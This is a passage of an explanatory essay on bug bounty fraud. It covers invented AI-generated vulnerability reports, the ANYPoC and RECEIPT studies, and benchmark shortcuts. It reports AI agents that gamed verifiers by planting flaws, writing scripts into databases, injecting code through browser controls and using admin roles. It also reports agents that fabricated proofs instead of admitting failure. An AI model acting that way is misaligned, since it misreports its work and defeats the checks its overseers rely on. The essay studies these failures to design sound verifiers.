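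The crash supposedly happened in a function called "ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame". A reviewer who hasn't memorized the library's functions may take such a specific name as a sign that the reporter has read the code. A text search would show that the function doesn't exist, but the reporter can then claim to have meant another version, as this one did.

Debugger output normally exists only because somebody ran the program, so reviewers tend to treat it as the record of an experiment. In a report, however, it is only text, which anyone can type and a language model can easily generate. The register contents make this text more convincing because they match the rest of the report, so a reviewer who checks the report for internal consistency will find it consistent. One register supposedly held 4141414141414141, which is the letter A eight times in ASCII. The attack script sends long runs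 of As, so the value would suggest that the attacker's data had overwritten curl's memory.

The false crash takes advantage of the reviewer's good faith. When a reviewer can't reproduce an honest report, the cause is often a different software version or a set-up mistake, so a fair reviewer asks for help before rejecting it. The broken patch gave curl's team a reason to ask for help too.

Length and tone also help fabricated reports get attention. According to Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025), most bad reports written by people are a few lines long with little explanation, while the fabricated ones are long and neatly formatted. Reviewers who had learned to associate a detailed report with hours of work would spend more time on it. Security reports also take priority over other work, so an alarming one gets attention quickly. One of curl's reporters accidentally pasted in the prompt,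 which ended with "and make it sound alarming".

Reviewers could catch all of these inventions by checking outside the report. Searching the source code would show that the function doesn't exist, and running the attack would expose the other inventions.

### The people behind the reports

Gooding describes such reports as deliberate misuse of language models. Stenberg suspects money attracts the senders, but he also thinks many of them believe they are helping. In his February 2026 slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, he calls the human involved a "copy-and-paste proxy" for the model.

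In May 2026, the Financial Times' *‘Never-ending’ AI slop strains corporate hacking reward schemes* and Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* carried a more detailed breakdown from Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, a security company that runs its own bounty. He distinguished three groups: amateurs looking for bugs for the first time, established researchers who were "sometimes getting led on" by their agents, and experienced AI developers who had built systems that scanned software and submitted reports automatically. He said these systems were "creating absolute carnage".

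Penalties should affect these groups differently. A beginner who trusts the model believes that nearly every candidate is real, and so thinks even a large penalty for false reports is unlikely to apply. An established researcher has a reputation to lose and knows how to check a finding. But Zheng and colleagues found that reviewers were more lenient with reporters who had high reputations, so an established researcher's false report may get further. The developers of automatic systems are the closest human equivalent of an AI security agent's operator. They can add a check once and apply it to every report, so they should respond best to penalties if they pay attention to the verdicts on their reports.

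After the May 2025 case, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a bug to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would immediately ban anyone whose report it judged to be AI slop. By his account, the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open new accounts.

### Agents that would rather produce a proof than admit failure

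The earlier prediction about invention implies that if a verifier reads evidence without running it, agents will make up evidence for a false report instead of admitting that they can't prove it.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *ANYPoC*. They gave AI agents 192 reports about seven large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Half were true and half were false, and each half was split evenly between reports from a language model and reports from people. For every report, the agent had to produce a working proof of concept or say that this was impossible. The researchers then judged each proof by hand. They tested two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and compared each with a version of their own system, AnyPoC, built on the same agent and model.

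| System | False reports rejected (of 96) | True reports with a valid proof (of 96) | Invalid proofs, all reports | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 43 | 143 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 82 | 62 | 20 | $5.02 |
| Codex | 14 | 47 | 122 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 92 | 61 | 6 | $2.61 |

The two ordinary agents produced a supposed proof of a nonexistent bug in 174 of 192 attempts (91%) on false reports. Their proofs were also invalid in nearly half of their attempts on true reports. A reviewer who accepted everything they offered as proof would have been right only a quarter of the time. AnyPoC rejected 174 false reports, 9.7 times as many as the 18 that the ordinary agents rejected.

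AnyPoC divides the work among three agents. The analyser compares the report with the source code and documentation before any agent tries to prove it. One report claimed that a memory operation in the program Wasmtime broke a rule of the Rust programming language. The analyser looked up two versions of the documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report.

The generator then writes a proof of concept and revises it until it seems to work. A second prompt tells it to run the final version again and save the output, because Zhao and colleagues had seen generators finish without running their proofs correctly. The generator may also give up, and AnyPoC then discards the report.

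The checker works in a fresh environment and cannot see the generator's reasoning. It first writes down what a reviewer should observe if the bug is real, then reruns the proof and checks for it. It is instructed to trust its own results over the generator's. For a report about a number too large for its storage space, the checker predicted a particular error message, did not get it under several settings, and rejected the proof.

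The analyser made 72% of the rejections of false reports, the generator 21% and the checker only 7%, so rerunning the proofs contributed less than one might expect. The analyser went first, so it got the easy cases, and the checker saw only the false reports that the other two had missed. Even so, the prediction needs correcting, because reading can catch most false reports if the reader compares them with the code. Reviewers who look only at the report are most at risk of being fooled.

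The headline figure somewhat overstates AnyPoC's advantage, because Zhao and colleagues drew the 48 false reports written by a language model from those AnyPoC had already rejected. The false reports from people were not selected this way, and AnyPoC rejected 87 of them while the ordinary agents rejected 11, a 7.9-fold difference. AnyPoC also gave up on 61 of its 192 attempts at true reports, while the ordinary agents gave up on 11, so using it to screen reports would lose some real bugs.

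A larger problem for the prediction is that an invalid proof isn't always invented. Zhao and colleagues report hallucinated traces, meaning made-up records of what a program did when it ran. But they also counted a proof as invalid if it needed an unrealistic set-up or stopped because of an unrelated error, and they don't say how many proofs were invalid for each reason. They also didn't vary whether anyone would rerun the proof, so the experiment can't show that agents adapt their inventions to a lax verifier. It does show that two capable agents rarely admitted failure when that was the right answer, and the prediction depends mostly on this finding.

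The researchers also used AnyPoC to look for new bugs in 12 programs. A simple AI bug-finder produced about 2,700 candidate reports, and three people used AnyPoC to narrow these to 121 new bugs. Developers have confirmed 108 of them and fixed 92. Most were ordinary bugs, and only two had received an official vulnerability number. About 4% of the candidate reports were genuine new bugs. That fits the prediction that more than half of an unscreened agent's reports will be invalid, although the other candidates included duplicates and perhaps some real bugs that AnyPoC missed.

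### Why curl's invented reports disappeared

In mid-2025 Stenberg estimated that AI slop made up about 20% of curl's submissions, and by February 2026 his estimate was 30 to 70%. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) described more numerous and better reports, and contributors to more than two dozen other open-source projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent.

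One possible explanation is that curl stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026, but the number of reports went up afterwards. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement by Stenberg that the rate in May was four to five times that of 2024. Ending payment could still have driven away the people who invented flaws, while others with better tools took their place. However, one listener at Stenberg's February talk came from a project that had never offered a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase in slop. Stenberg wrote on 4 February that ending the bounty "may not make much difference", though he had only a few days of data by then.

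Stenberg credits better tools for the decline. When someone asked in April what had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That isn't quite right, since curl had ended its bounty and had left and rejoined HackerOne within the previous three months. His explanation is still plausible, because a better model makes fewer mistakes about code. But the two ordinary agents in the AnyPoC experiment used models from shortly before the decline, and they produced false proofs nine times out of ten. Either later models improved very quickly, or reporters were using them differently from the researchers.

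Working proofs of concept have become easier to produce, which may be part of the answer. Stenberg writes that a proof of concept used to be a really complicated part of the reporter's work and is now "just a prompt or two". A reporter who asks for a proof and runs it will often discover that a finding is false before submitting it. In the economic model, h has fallen, so checking makes sense even for someone who has little to lose from a rejection. The fall in h is also a result of better AI models, so the two explanations overlap.

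If that is what happened, invented reports should persist where outsiders can't easily run the software. There is some sign of this. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes a recent report so vivid that the company's engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce it before finding that it was entirely fabricated. Sophos is an experienced reviewer, having received 7,091 submissions since 2017, but its products are closed-source, while anyone can download curl and test a claim against it. Sophos suggests replaying each proof in a clean copy of the product before a person reads the report. It also suggests planting plausible but fake flaws to expose people who report flaws without checking them.

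Sophos still pays bounties, so its experience also fits the payment explanation, as does Bugcrowd's. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, just as curl's were improving, and Computing reports that most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. Google's frozen open-source programme is harder to reconcile with the easy-proof explanation, because outsiders can get that code. But the complaints there were about poor research, which can mean misreading something real. Better tools, including easy proofs, are probably the main reason that forged crashes and debugger sessions disappeared from curl's inbox. It is much less certain whether they would have disappeared if curl had kept paying.

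## Proofs of concept that pass without a vulnerability

Now that a proof of concept can take only a prompt or two, programmes can reasonably demand one with every report, and many do. Immunefi, which runs bounties for cryptocurrency software, asks for runnable exploit code instead of a list of steps or pseudocode (*How to Submit Bug Reports That Get Paid*). Where a programme requires a proof, Immunefi treats a missing or incomplete one as a violation of its rules. Cantina, which runs bug-hunting competitions, wants code that compiles and demonstrates the impact of any high- or medium-severity flaw, although it exempts researchers with a reputation score of 80 or more. Apple asks for a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, and asks researchers not to send lengthy AI-generated descriptions.

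The case for these rules is that a reviewer can run a script instead of judging how convincing a report sounds. A rule against proofs that don't run would have let reviewers reject the invented curl report of May 2025 once they found that its patch was broken. In the economic model, such a rule lowers q, the chance that a programme pays for a false report, but no longer adds much to c, the cost of sending one.

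A working proof of concept shows only that something happened on one machine, set up in one way. It demonstrates a vulnerability only if an attacker could make the same thing happen with the access a real attacker would start with, and harm someone else by doing so. A programme's threat model sets out these conditions, and a proof of concept can run perfectly without meeting them.

### Proofs that people have submitted

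The simplest example is self-XSS, which is cross-site scripting that runs only in the browser of the person who typed in the script. The script does run, but it affects only the attacker.

Microsoft regularly receives proofs of concept that work only for an administrator. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, describes them on the company's developer blog. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2013) describes a report that a file with a certain name in a certain directory could force the machine to restart. Microsoft agreed to fix the bug, but it was not a vulnerability because only administrators can write to that directory, and they can already restart the machine. Microsoft's 2024 post of nearly the same title describes a reported "bypass" of a security feature in which an administrator turned the feature off. Chen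 sees so many of these reports that he wrote about the same kind again in Microsoft's July 2026 post before realising that he was repeating himself.

Some reporters defend such proofs when challenged. Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side* describes an attack that needed a malicious file in a system folder that only administrators can write to. The reporter answered that "obtaining administrator rights is trivial". Even if that were true, the attack would give an administrator no new rights.

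Other proofs depend on how the reporter prepared the test system. In Microsoft's 2018 post, the reporter's instructions began with setting up a company network, putting an installation package in a shared folder, and configuring the other machines to install it. The attacker then replaced the package with a malicious one. The attack works only if the administrator has left the package where an attacker can overwrite it.

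Many more proofs of this kind followed the discovery of React2Shell, a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counts nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality and describes a flood of fakes. In December 2025 the website React2Shell warned that many supposed proofs worked only if a developer had deliberately let visitors call a dangerous function, such as one that runs commands on the server. That would be unsafe even without the flaw. Some people probably used language models to write these proofs, so this episode is weaker evidence about human behavior than Microsoft's older cases.

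Most of these reporters may have been honest. Most people have administrator rights on their own computers, so a researcher testing at home may never meet the permission check that would stop a real attacker. Programmes exclude such findings whatever the reporter's motive. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* rules out flaws that require local access to a system, and a programme page on Immunefi rules out effects on test or mock files.

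A dishonest reporter could also plant a flaw and then claim the bounty for finding it. There seems to be no well-documented public case of this. The closest example is hypothetical. *Creator‑Inserted Backdoor Leading to Self‑Triggered Good‑Faith CORRUPTED Outcome* (2026), a CodeHawks contest entry, describes an attack in which the creator of a blockchain project hides a flaw in its code, waits for other people to deposit money in a pool tied to the project's security, and exploits the flaw from a second account. The creator then poses as a well-meaning hacker, claims the bounty, and empties the pool.

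Most bounty hunters can't plant a flaw because they can't change the code. An employee or a trusted open-source contributor could, but the change history would probably show who added it.

### How an agent fooled a browser check

An AI security agent can often change the code it is testing. Operators commonly give "white-box" agents the source code, a command line on the test machine and several sets of login details, because this access helps the agents find real flaws. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) studied what such an agent does with this access when looking for cross-site scripting.

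Cross-site scripting works because a browser generally runs any script in a page as if the website had written it. In the earlier example of the shop's search page, the attacker's script can therefore read what the customer sees and act through the customer's account. In the stored form, the attacker saves the script on the site, for example in a comment that other people will read. In the reflected form, the attacker puts the script in a link, and the site copies it into the page that the victim opens. A well-built site converts the script into harmless text before adding it to the page, so the browser displays the script instead of running it.

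That last difference often confused the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It would fetch a page with a command-line tool, see its script in the returned text, and report success, although no browser had run it. Opening the page in a real browser and checking that the script runs, as XBOW's validators did, would catch this mistake. But Lyu and colleagues found three ways the agent could pass that check without a real vulnerability.

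One way to cheat was to contaminate the application. An attacker has to get the script in through the website, but the agent could write it straight into the database with a command on the server. It could also edit the application's source code to add the vulnerability that it later reported. This is planting a flaw, a kind of fraud that is hard to document among people.

The agent could also trigger the verifier directly. It controlled the software that operated the test browser, so it could insert the script into the open page. The verifier then detected that a script had run, even though the website had not caused it to run.

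The remaining method, which people also use, was to test from the wrong role. A script might run only in the attacker's own browser, or the agent might log in as an administrator and use a feature that lets administrators add their own code to pages. Agents often receive administrator accounts to explore the whole application, so this is easy to do by mistake or on purpose.

### What each defence takes away

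RECEIPT, the verifier that Lyu and colleagues built, lets the agent explore one copy of the application freely but accepts none of the results as evidence. To report a suspected flaw, the agent submits a proof with a script for the attacker, the address of the page the victim visits, and a list of the victim's actions. RECEIPT replays the proof on a separate copy and returns feedback if the proof fails.

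RECEIPT restores this second copy to a clean state before every replay and transfers only the submitted proof, so nothing the agent wrote into the first copy's database or source code carries over. A proof can still involve several steps, but the attacker's script has to create whatever it needs through the website.

The attacker's script may contain any code, but it runs in a sandbox from which it can only send web requests to the application. The victim's part can only be a list of ordinary actions, such as clicking, scrolling or filling in a field, which RECEIPT carries out in the victim's browser. Because this list cannot include code, the agent cannot insert a script into the page directly.

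Before each run, the researchers use the project's security documentation to decide who counts as the attacker and who as the victim. RECEIPT itself logs the victim in, and it gives the attacker's script only the attacker's login details. It also changes the passwords of more privileged accounts so that the agent can't use any it saw while exploring. RECEIPT restricts only the access that the attacker starts with, so an attacker who gains extra privileges through a genuine bug can still use them.

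Finally, RECEIPT gives each attempt a random, single-use token. It accepts the proof only if a script in the victim's browser calls a monitoring function with that token, so a script that was already on the page doesn't count.

Lyu and colleagues added the defences one at a time on 27 applications, keeping the agent and model the same, to measure what each one contributed.

| How the system decides that a finding is real | Reports | Real | False | Precision |
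|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| A monitored browser must run the script | 111 | 10 | 101 | 9% |
| As above, with a clean copy for each replay | 67 | 13 | 54 | 19% |
| As above, with limits on what the proof can do | 32 | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| As above, with separate attacker and victim roles (full RECEIPT) | 14 | 14 | 0 | 100% |

The browser check alone gave much lower precision than no independent check. Judged only by the number of "browser-confirmed" findings, the results improved tenfold, from 11 to 111, but 101 of the 111 were false.

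The likely explanation is that the agent had to satisfy a browser check instead of its own judgment. When it judged its own work, it stopped once it believed it had succeeded, often because it had mistaken displayed text for a running script. The browser check rejected that mistake, so the agent had to keep trying until the browser registered a script. The easiest way to make that happen was often to run commands on the server. In the economic model, q was a property of the reviewer, but an agent that can write to the verifier's database can raise q almost to 1.

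The browser check doubled the number of real findings from 5 to 10. Without it, the agent judged its own work and often stopped too early. The check also added 95 false reports. At $50 per invalid report, the low end of the range used earlier, these would cost a programme $4,750, or $950 for each extra real flaw.

The differences between the rows don't measure exactly how many false reports each defence blocked. The number of real findings changes from row to row, so the agent's behaviour probably changed too. The order of the defences also matters, because a report that both contaminated the database and used an administrator account would disappear when RECEIPT added the clean copy and so wouldn't count towards role separation.

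### How far to trust the perfect score

Lyu and colleagues also compared RECEIPT with other methods on the latest releases of 50 open-source web applications, including the 27 above. When the agent judged its own work, it reported 27 flaws, of which 10 were real (37%). Four of those ten proofs worked as submitted, and the researchers had to repair the other six. With RECEIPT, the same agent reported 30 flaws, all of them real. Of these, 24 were previously unknown, and maintainers had acknowledged 12 of those 24 when the paper appeared. The budget was $20 of model use per application, so the 30 flaws cost at most about $33 each to find.

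Three conventional scanners, which test a site from outside without its source code, found no real flaws. They produced 32 false candidates between them and failed to get past the start or login pages of 19 to 28 of the applications. Taking away the access that lets an agent cheat would therefore also take away much of what makes the agent useful.

One of the new flaws, in the wiki program Docmost, shows why. Docmost let users attach SVG images, which can contain scripts, and had a public address that was supposed to serve only safe profile pictures. The agent read the source code and worked out that a specially written link could make that address serve an attached SVG, whose script would then run in the browser of anyone who opened the link. A scanner would have had to find this combination by chance. Docmost's developers have fixed the flaw.

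For a separate test, the researchers collected 45 versions of applications with known cross-site scripting flaws. To keep the agent from remembering or looking up the answers, they used only flaws disclosed after the model's August 2025 training cut-off, removed later code changes and any text about the flaw, and blocked internet access. RECEIPT confirmed the known flaw in 36% of cases and a different real flaw in another 13%. It accepted nothing false, but it missed about half the targets. Lyu and colleagues attribute those misses to the agent's search, because the agent either never found the vulnerable code or couldn't build a proof that RECEIPT accepted.

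The leak controls would be hard to copy in some experiments. In their AnyPoC study, Zhao and colleagues had to give the agents internet access because the agents needed documentation and extra software. Two of the researchers read all the logs and found no signs that agents had looked up existing proofs of concept, though they concede that an agent could hide such a search inside a complicated script.

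RECEIPT's true precision may be lower than the perfect score it reports, because thirty correct reports out of thirty are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The researchers also checked the reports manually against the same definition of a real flaw that they had built into the verifier, so if they assigned the attacker's role wrongly, both checks could be wrong in the same way. Of the 12 findings that the paper describes individually, two have an administrator as the attacker. Maintainers fixed one and acknowledged the other, so they evidently thought both were worth addressing, but a stricter programme might have rejected them.

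The study also used only one agent and one model, and stronger models have come out since. They may be better at finding real flaws, and so need shortcuts less, or they may be better at finding weaknesses in the verifier. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Against stronger models, the clean copy and the sandbox should work better than a defence that tries to detect cheating, because they don't depend on the agent being easy to catch.

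### The same behaviour in other tests

Earlier work on other kinds of flaws suggests that these tricks are not peculiar to cross-site scripting, which is unusual in needing a victim's browser. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes agents that had to install vulnerable software and reproduce a published flaw. Some built a mock version of the project instead of installing the real one, or added vulnerabilities to the code to make the attack easier. The researchers had to assign a separate "critic" agent to look for this.

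*PoC-Gym* (2026) found related failures when language models wrote proofs for known vulnerabilities. Some proofs simply contained the expected result of the attack. Others attacked an imitation of the vulnerable code in a new program instead of the real software. A third group used a software feature as its developers intended and presented the result as an exploit. One proof printed a success message even after its own test had failed.

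Vulnerability benchmarks had the same weakness before these models existed. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications with known flaws. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that its developers tightened two of its checks in 2025. One type of task required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the benchmark checked only whether anything had contacted it. An agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model even then, kept passing a supposedly difficult task by contacting the server directly. The developers changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, and success rates on the three affected tasks fell by up to 10%.

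In the other type of task, the agent had to use a database flaw to extract information. The benchmark checked the database log for a delay command, which could appear there without running. Zhu and colleagues changed the check so that the agent had to extract data from a particular column. Success rates on these nine tasks fell by up to 32.5%. At least some of the earlier passes may have come from failed attacks that left the command in the log, without the agent attempting a shortcut.

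*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between unearned passes that exploit the grader and those that only reveal a weak one. In one example, an agent got credit for tests it had put in the wrong file, with no sign that it was targeting the grader. Both kinds of pass count as reward gaming, but a better test may be enough to prevent the accidental kind, while an agent looking for an exploit may find another one.

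In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an auditing system called BenchJack to look for shortcuts in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, none of them specifically about finding vulnerabilities. BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Because it was designed to find shortcuts, these results show what is possible, not how often agents cheat on normal tasks.

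The researchers then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original tricks, but when BenchJack tried again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had good isolation and strict scoring, and up to three further rounds brought the share below 10%. The others had deeper problems that repairs to the code could not fix, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same place. This supports the approach in RECEIPT, where the important defences limit what the agent can reach.

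Hiding the verifier's code may reduce cheating, but it doesn't prevent it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks without showing them how the verifiers worked. The models succeeded on 22%. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, they succeeded on 53%. BenchJack, which could read the benchmark's code, cheated successfully on nearly all the tasks in its own Terminal-Bench audit. The methods differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the code.

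Some newer benchmarks have included isolation from the start. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, the verifier rebuilds the agent's program from its source code instead of using the finished version the agent left. It runs the program under an account that can't read the expected answers or write the score, and shuts down the agent's other processes before scoring. The developers also attacked their own verifiers while building the benchmark.

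### Planted secrets, and flaws that leave no clear signal

A verifier needs an event that happens only if the attack worked. For cross-site scripting, that event is a script running in the victim's browser. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses planted secrets to create such events for eight other effects of attacks on web applications. To test whether an agent can read a forbidden file, the verifier puts a random value in the file and asks the agent for it. To test whether the agent can run commands on the server, the verifier waits for the server to connect to a listening program.

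The agent runs on one machine, and the application and verifier run on another. The agent can send requests to the application and submit evidence to the verifier, but a network rule stops it from reaching the listening program. A connection to that program can therefore come only from the application's machine, which prevents the kind of shortcut CVE-Bench's agent had used.

Ulysses needs this independence because its agents are poor judges of their own success. Oke and colleagues tested them on 339 deliberately written examples, 129 of which were vulnerable. When the full system decided for itself whether an attack had worked, it was right 42% of the time, and a simpler agent was right 19% of the time. The code analysers that supplied the suspected flaws were right about half the time. An agent's claim to have exploited a flaw therefore seems to have been weaker evidence than the unconfirmed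 warning it started from, although the researchers may have counted success somewhat differently for the two.

A sample script in the paper also shows why a proof of concept's own output is such weak evidence. The script reports success after any server reply except one particular error message. Ulysses ignores that report and waits for the connection.

On 25 real web applications with published flaws, Ulysses produced working proofs for 10 with a short public description of the flaw and for 4 without one. The verifier confirms only that the effect occurred, not which flaw the agent used. When the agent has a description, an additional check compares the request with the published flaw, including the level of access the attack requires. Without a description, this check is absent, so an attack that relied on too much access could in principle pass. Planted secrets solve much of the tampering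 problem but don't replace RECEIPT's separation of roles.

Several types of flaw don't fit this approach well. Ulysses doesn't cover cross-site scripting, because the effect occurs in the browser, not on the server. It doesn't cover memory errors either, although other systems can detect many of those when the program crashes. Both types of flaw produce good signals for a verifier in the right set-up. Denial of service, where an attacker makes a service slow or unavailable, is harder to verify. A verifier can measure a delay, but somebody still has to decide how long the delay must be to matter and how much traffic an attacker could realistically send.

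Information disclosure is also hard to verify. A verifier can easily confirm that a visitor downloaded a file, but not that the file was supposed to be private. Some of the reporters in Zheng and colleagues' collection misjudged this. A planted secret avoids the problem because it is known to be private, but only the organisation can plant one. A bounty hunter who finds an exposed document on a live site still needs a person to say whether it should have been there. Flaws in business rules, such as a discount that a customer can use twice, also need a person's judgement because the owner may have intended the behaviour.

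### What a bounty programme can copy

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has bounty instructions for AI agents that resemble RECEIPT's defences. For most types of bug, a proof must run on a small private copy of the network or as a reproducible test of how a transaction changes the network's records. The Foundation rejects proofs that consist only of unit tests, which run a piece of code in isolation, because they leave out the protections a real network has. It also rejects proofs that start from an impossible situation, such as a network with no validators, the participants who confirm transactions. An agent that contaminates a database creates much the same kind of situation. The instructions require reviewers to try to reproduce the result and to reject the report if they can't.

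Replay is harder for other programmes. Anyone can make a clean copy of open-source software, but a live website may depend on customer data, outside payment services and years of accumulated settings. Its owner can test a proof on an internal copy, but that copy may lack the setting that makes the flaw possible, in which case an honest reporter would lose a bounty. RECEIPT also needs scripts to build each application, user accounts for every role and a documented threat model. A large company can probably afford this for its main products. It is much less likely to be worth it for a small programme that gets a few reports a month.

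A programme that can't manage all of this should still replay proofs on a system that the reporter has never touched. Replay alone would not solve the wrong-role problem, however. In the experiment on 27 applications, 18 of the 32 reports were false even after RECEIPT added the clean copy and the limits on the proof. The programme also has to use its own threat model to work out who is attacking whom. Chen's blog shows that people at Microsoft have been doing that by hand since at least 2013.

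### Where the human record misleads

The prediction about invention was that agents would make whatever kind of false finding the verifier fails to catch. The RECEIPT experiment tests this much better than AnyPoC did, because the verifier changed while the agent and the applications stayed the same. When the agent judged its own work, most false reports came from mistaking displayed text for a running script. When a browser had to run the script, the agent turned to changing the application, as predicted.

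The experiment is less informative about how often the agent tried to pass false findings, because the table counts the reports that each verifier accepted and the paper doesn't give the number that full RECEIPT rejected. The agent may have stopped producing false proofs, or it may have produced just as many and had them all rejected. The difference matters a good deal to a developer who wants an honest agent, while a programme gets a similar result either way, apart from the work of running the replays.

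The human record predicted that some proofs would run without showing a vulnerability, and was particularly good at predicting the wrong-role proofs. But it would have been a poor guide to how common each kind was. Of the 101 false reports that passed the browser check, only 18 had a counterpart among those left for role separation to remove. If the rows are roughly comparable, about four-fifths of the false reports depended on tampering with the application or the browser, and the human record contains hardly any examples of that.

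The difference probably has more to do with access than with honesty. A bounty hunter attacks someone else's system, and the owner checks the result. An agent in training or on a benchmark often works inside the system that produces its score, so a closer human comparison would be a disgruntled employee with administrator access.

If agents tamper because they have access to the target system, tampering should be common in training, on benchmarks and in companies' scans of their own software, but rare when an agent hunts for bounties on other people's websites. XBOW's results are consistent with this. Its agent had no command line on the websites it attacked, and only 28% of its decided reports were informative or not applicable. In the RECEIPT experiment, which used a similar browser check, 91% of the browser-confirmed reports were false. The lack of access can't explain the whole difference,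 because human review probably helped XBOW and its reports also covered other kinds of flaws.

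## Overstated severity: real bugs reported as serious vulnerabilities

A clean replay can show that a bug is real and that an attacker could trigger it. The programme must still decide how much harm the bug could do, and that decision usually sets the bounty. A reporter can therefore earn more by exaggerating the severity of a real bug.

### How one bug can get two scores

Programmes typically rate severity with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that GitLab's engineers use. The scorer answers eight questions about the flaw, and a fixed formula converts the answers into a score. Four questions concern the difficulty of the attack: where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a victim must do something. Three concern how much the attacker can read, change or disable. The last, called Scope, is whether the attack reaches beyond the authority of the vulnerable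 component. Scores below 4 are Low, 4 to 6.9 Medium, 7 to 8.9 High, and 9 or more Critical.

The answers are often debatable. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes software that let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. On Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, the vendor and the researcher agreed on a score of 8.1. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of flaws, gave it 3.5. The higher score rests on the assumption that an attacker would then take over the account, which the reporter never claimed. The table gives one set of answers that produces each score.

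| Question | Attacker takes over the account | Attacker only changes a detail |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the attacker? | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | Low |
| What privileges does it need? | An ordinary account | An ordinary account |
| Must a victim do something? | No | Yes |
| How much can the attacker read? | High | None |
| How much can the attacker change? | High | Low |
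| How much can the attacker put out of action? | None | None |
| Does the attack cross into another authority? | No | No |
| Score | 8.1 (High) | 3.5 (Low) |

When Scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies 8.22 by a weight for each of the four difficulty answers. For the takeover, that is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 2.84. The harm answers count as 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low and 0 for None. The takeover's two High answers give 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)], or 5.18. The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 8.1. Replacing only the harm answers with the milder ones lowers the score to 4.3, and also requiring the victim's help lowers it to 3.5, so most of the difference comes from one assumption about what the attacker would do next.

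Both scorers may have been honest. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, which defines the standard, the base score "assumes the reasonable worst case impact", and even specialists disagree about what is reasonable. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026) reports 84.4% agreement between GitHub's answers and those of NIST, the agency that runs the database. For one flaw, they agreed on seven of the eight answers and disagreed only about whether a leak of apparently unimportant information counted as harm.

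Bounty programs pay according to these differences. For attacks that begin with a malicious web page, Apple pays $10,000 for running code inside the browser process that displays the page, $300,000 for escaping that process's restrictions, and $1 million for control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. With gaps this wide, claiming the higher level can be profitable even if reviewers very rarely accept the claim.

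Severity-based pay also has benefits. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), nine interviewees argued that bounties should follow severity. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud products from their Google data, the total number of bugs no longer rose after the July 2024 reward increase, but bugs in the most sensitive products and reports of high merit still did. Researchers apparently found more of what Google most wanted. But Gal-Or and colleagues note that misclassifying severity weakens the incentive to look for severe flaws.

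### Exaggeration by people

When Stenberg announced the end of curl's bounty in January 2026, he complained about reporters who "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad and a critical vulnerability". He said they argued at length for their findings but rarely helped fix them. The crudest form of this exaggeration is the "beg bounty", an unsolicited email asking a company for money over something trivial, such as a missing email-security setting.

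Honest disagreements about severity can look much like deliberate exaggeration. In March 2022 a reporter found that curl could fail to notice when a server had closed a connection using MQTT, a messaging protocol, and would then loop endlessly, wasting processor time. The reporter called this a denial-of-service vulnerability. Stenberg replied that a server can always stall a transfer forever, so the flaw seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers. He fixed it as an ordinary bug, and the reporter disagreed with that classification. Both accepted that the loop was real, so reproducing it would not have resolved the disagreement. Stenberg also acknowledged that the reporter had put in work and stood to gain money and prestige if the bug was classed as a vulnerability.

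Studies that directly compare the severity reporters claimed with the severity finally assigned are hard to find. For curl, the closest evidence is an experienced maintainer's impression. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem and says curl could quickly place more than 90% of recent submissions below High. He gives no count of the severities the reporters had claimed.

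### Anthropic's scan of curl

The record of human bug bounty fraud suggests that as agents get better at proving bugs, invented flaws should become rare, while reports that overstate the severity of real bugs persist. Replaying a reported crash can show whether it happens, but not how much it matters.

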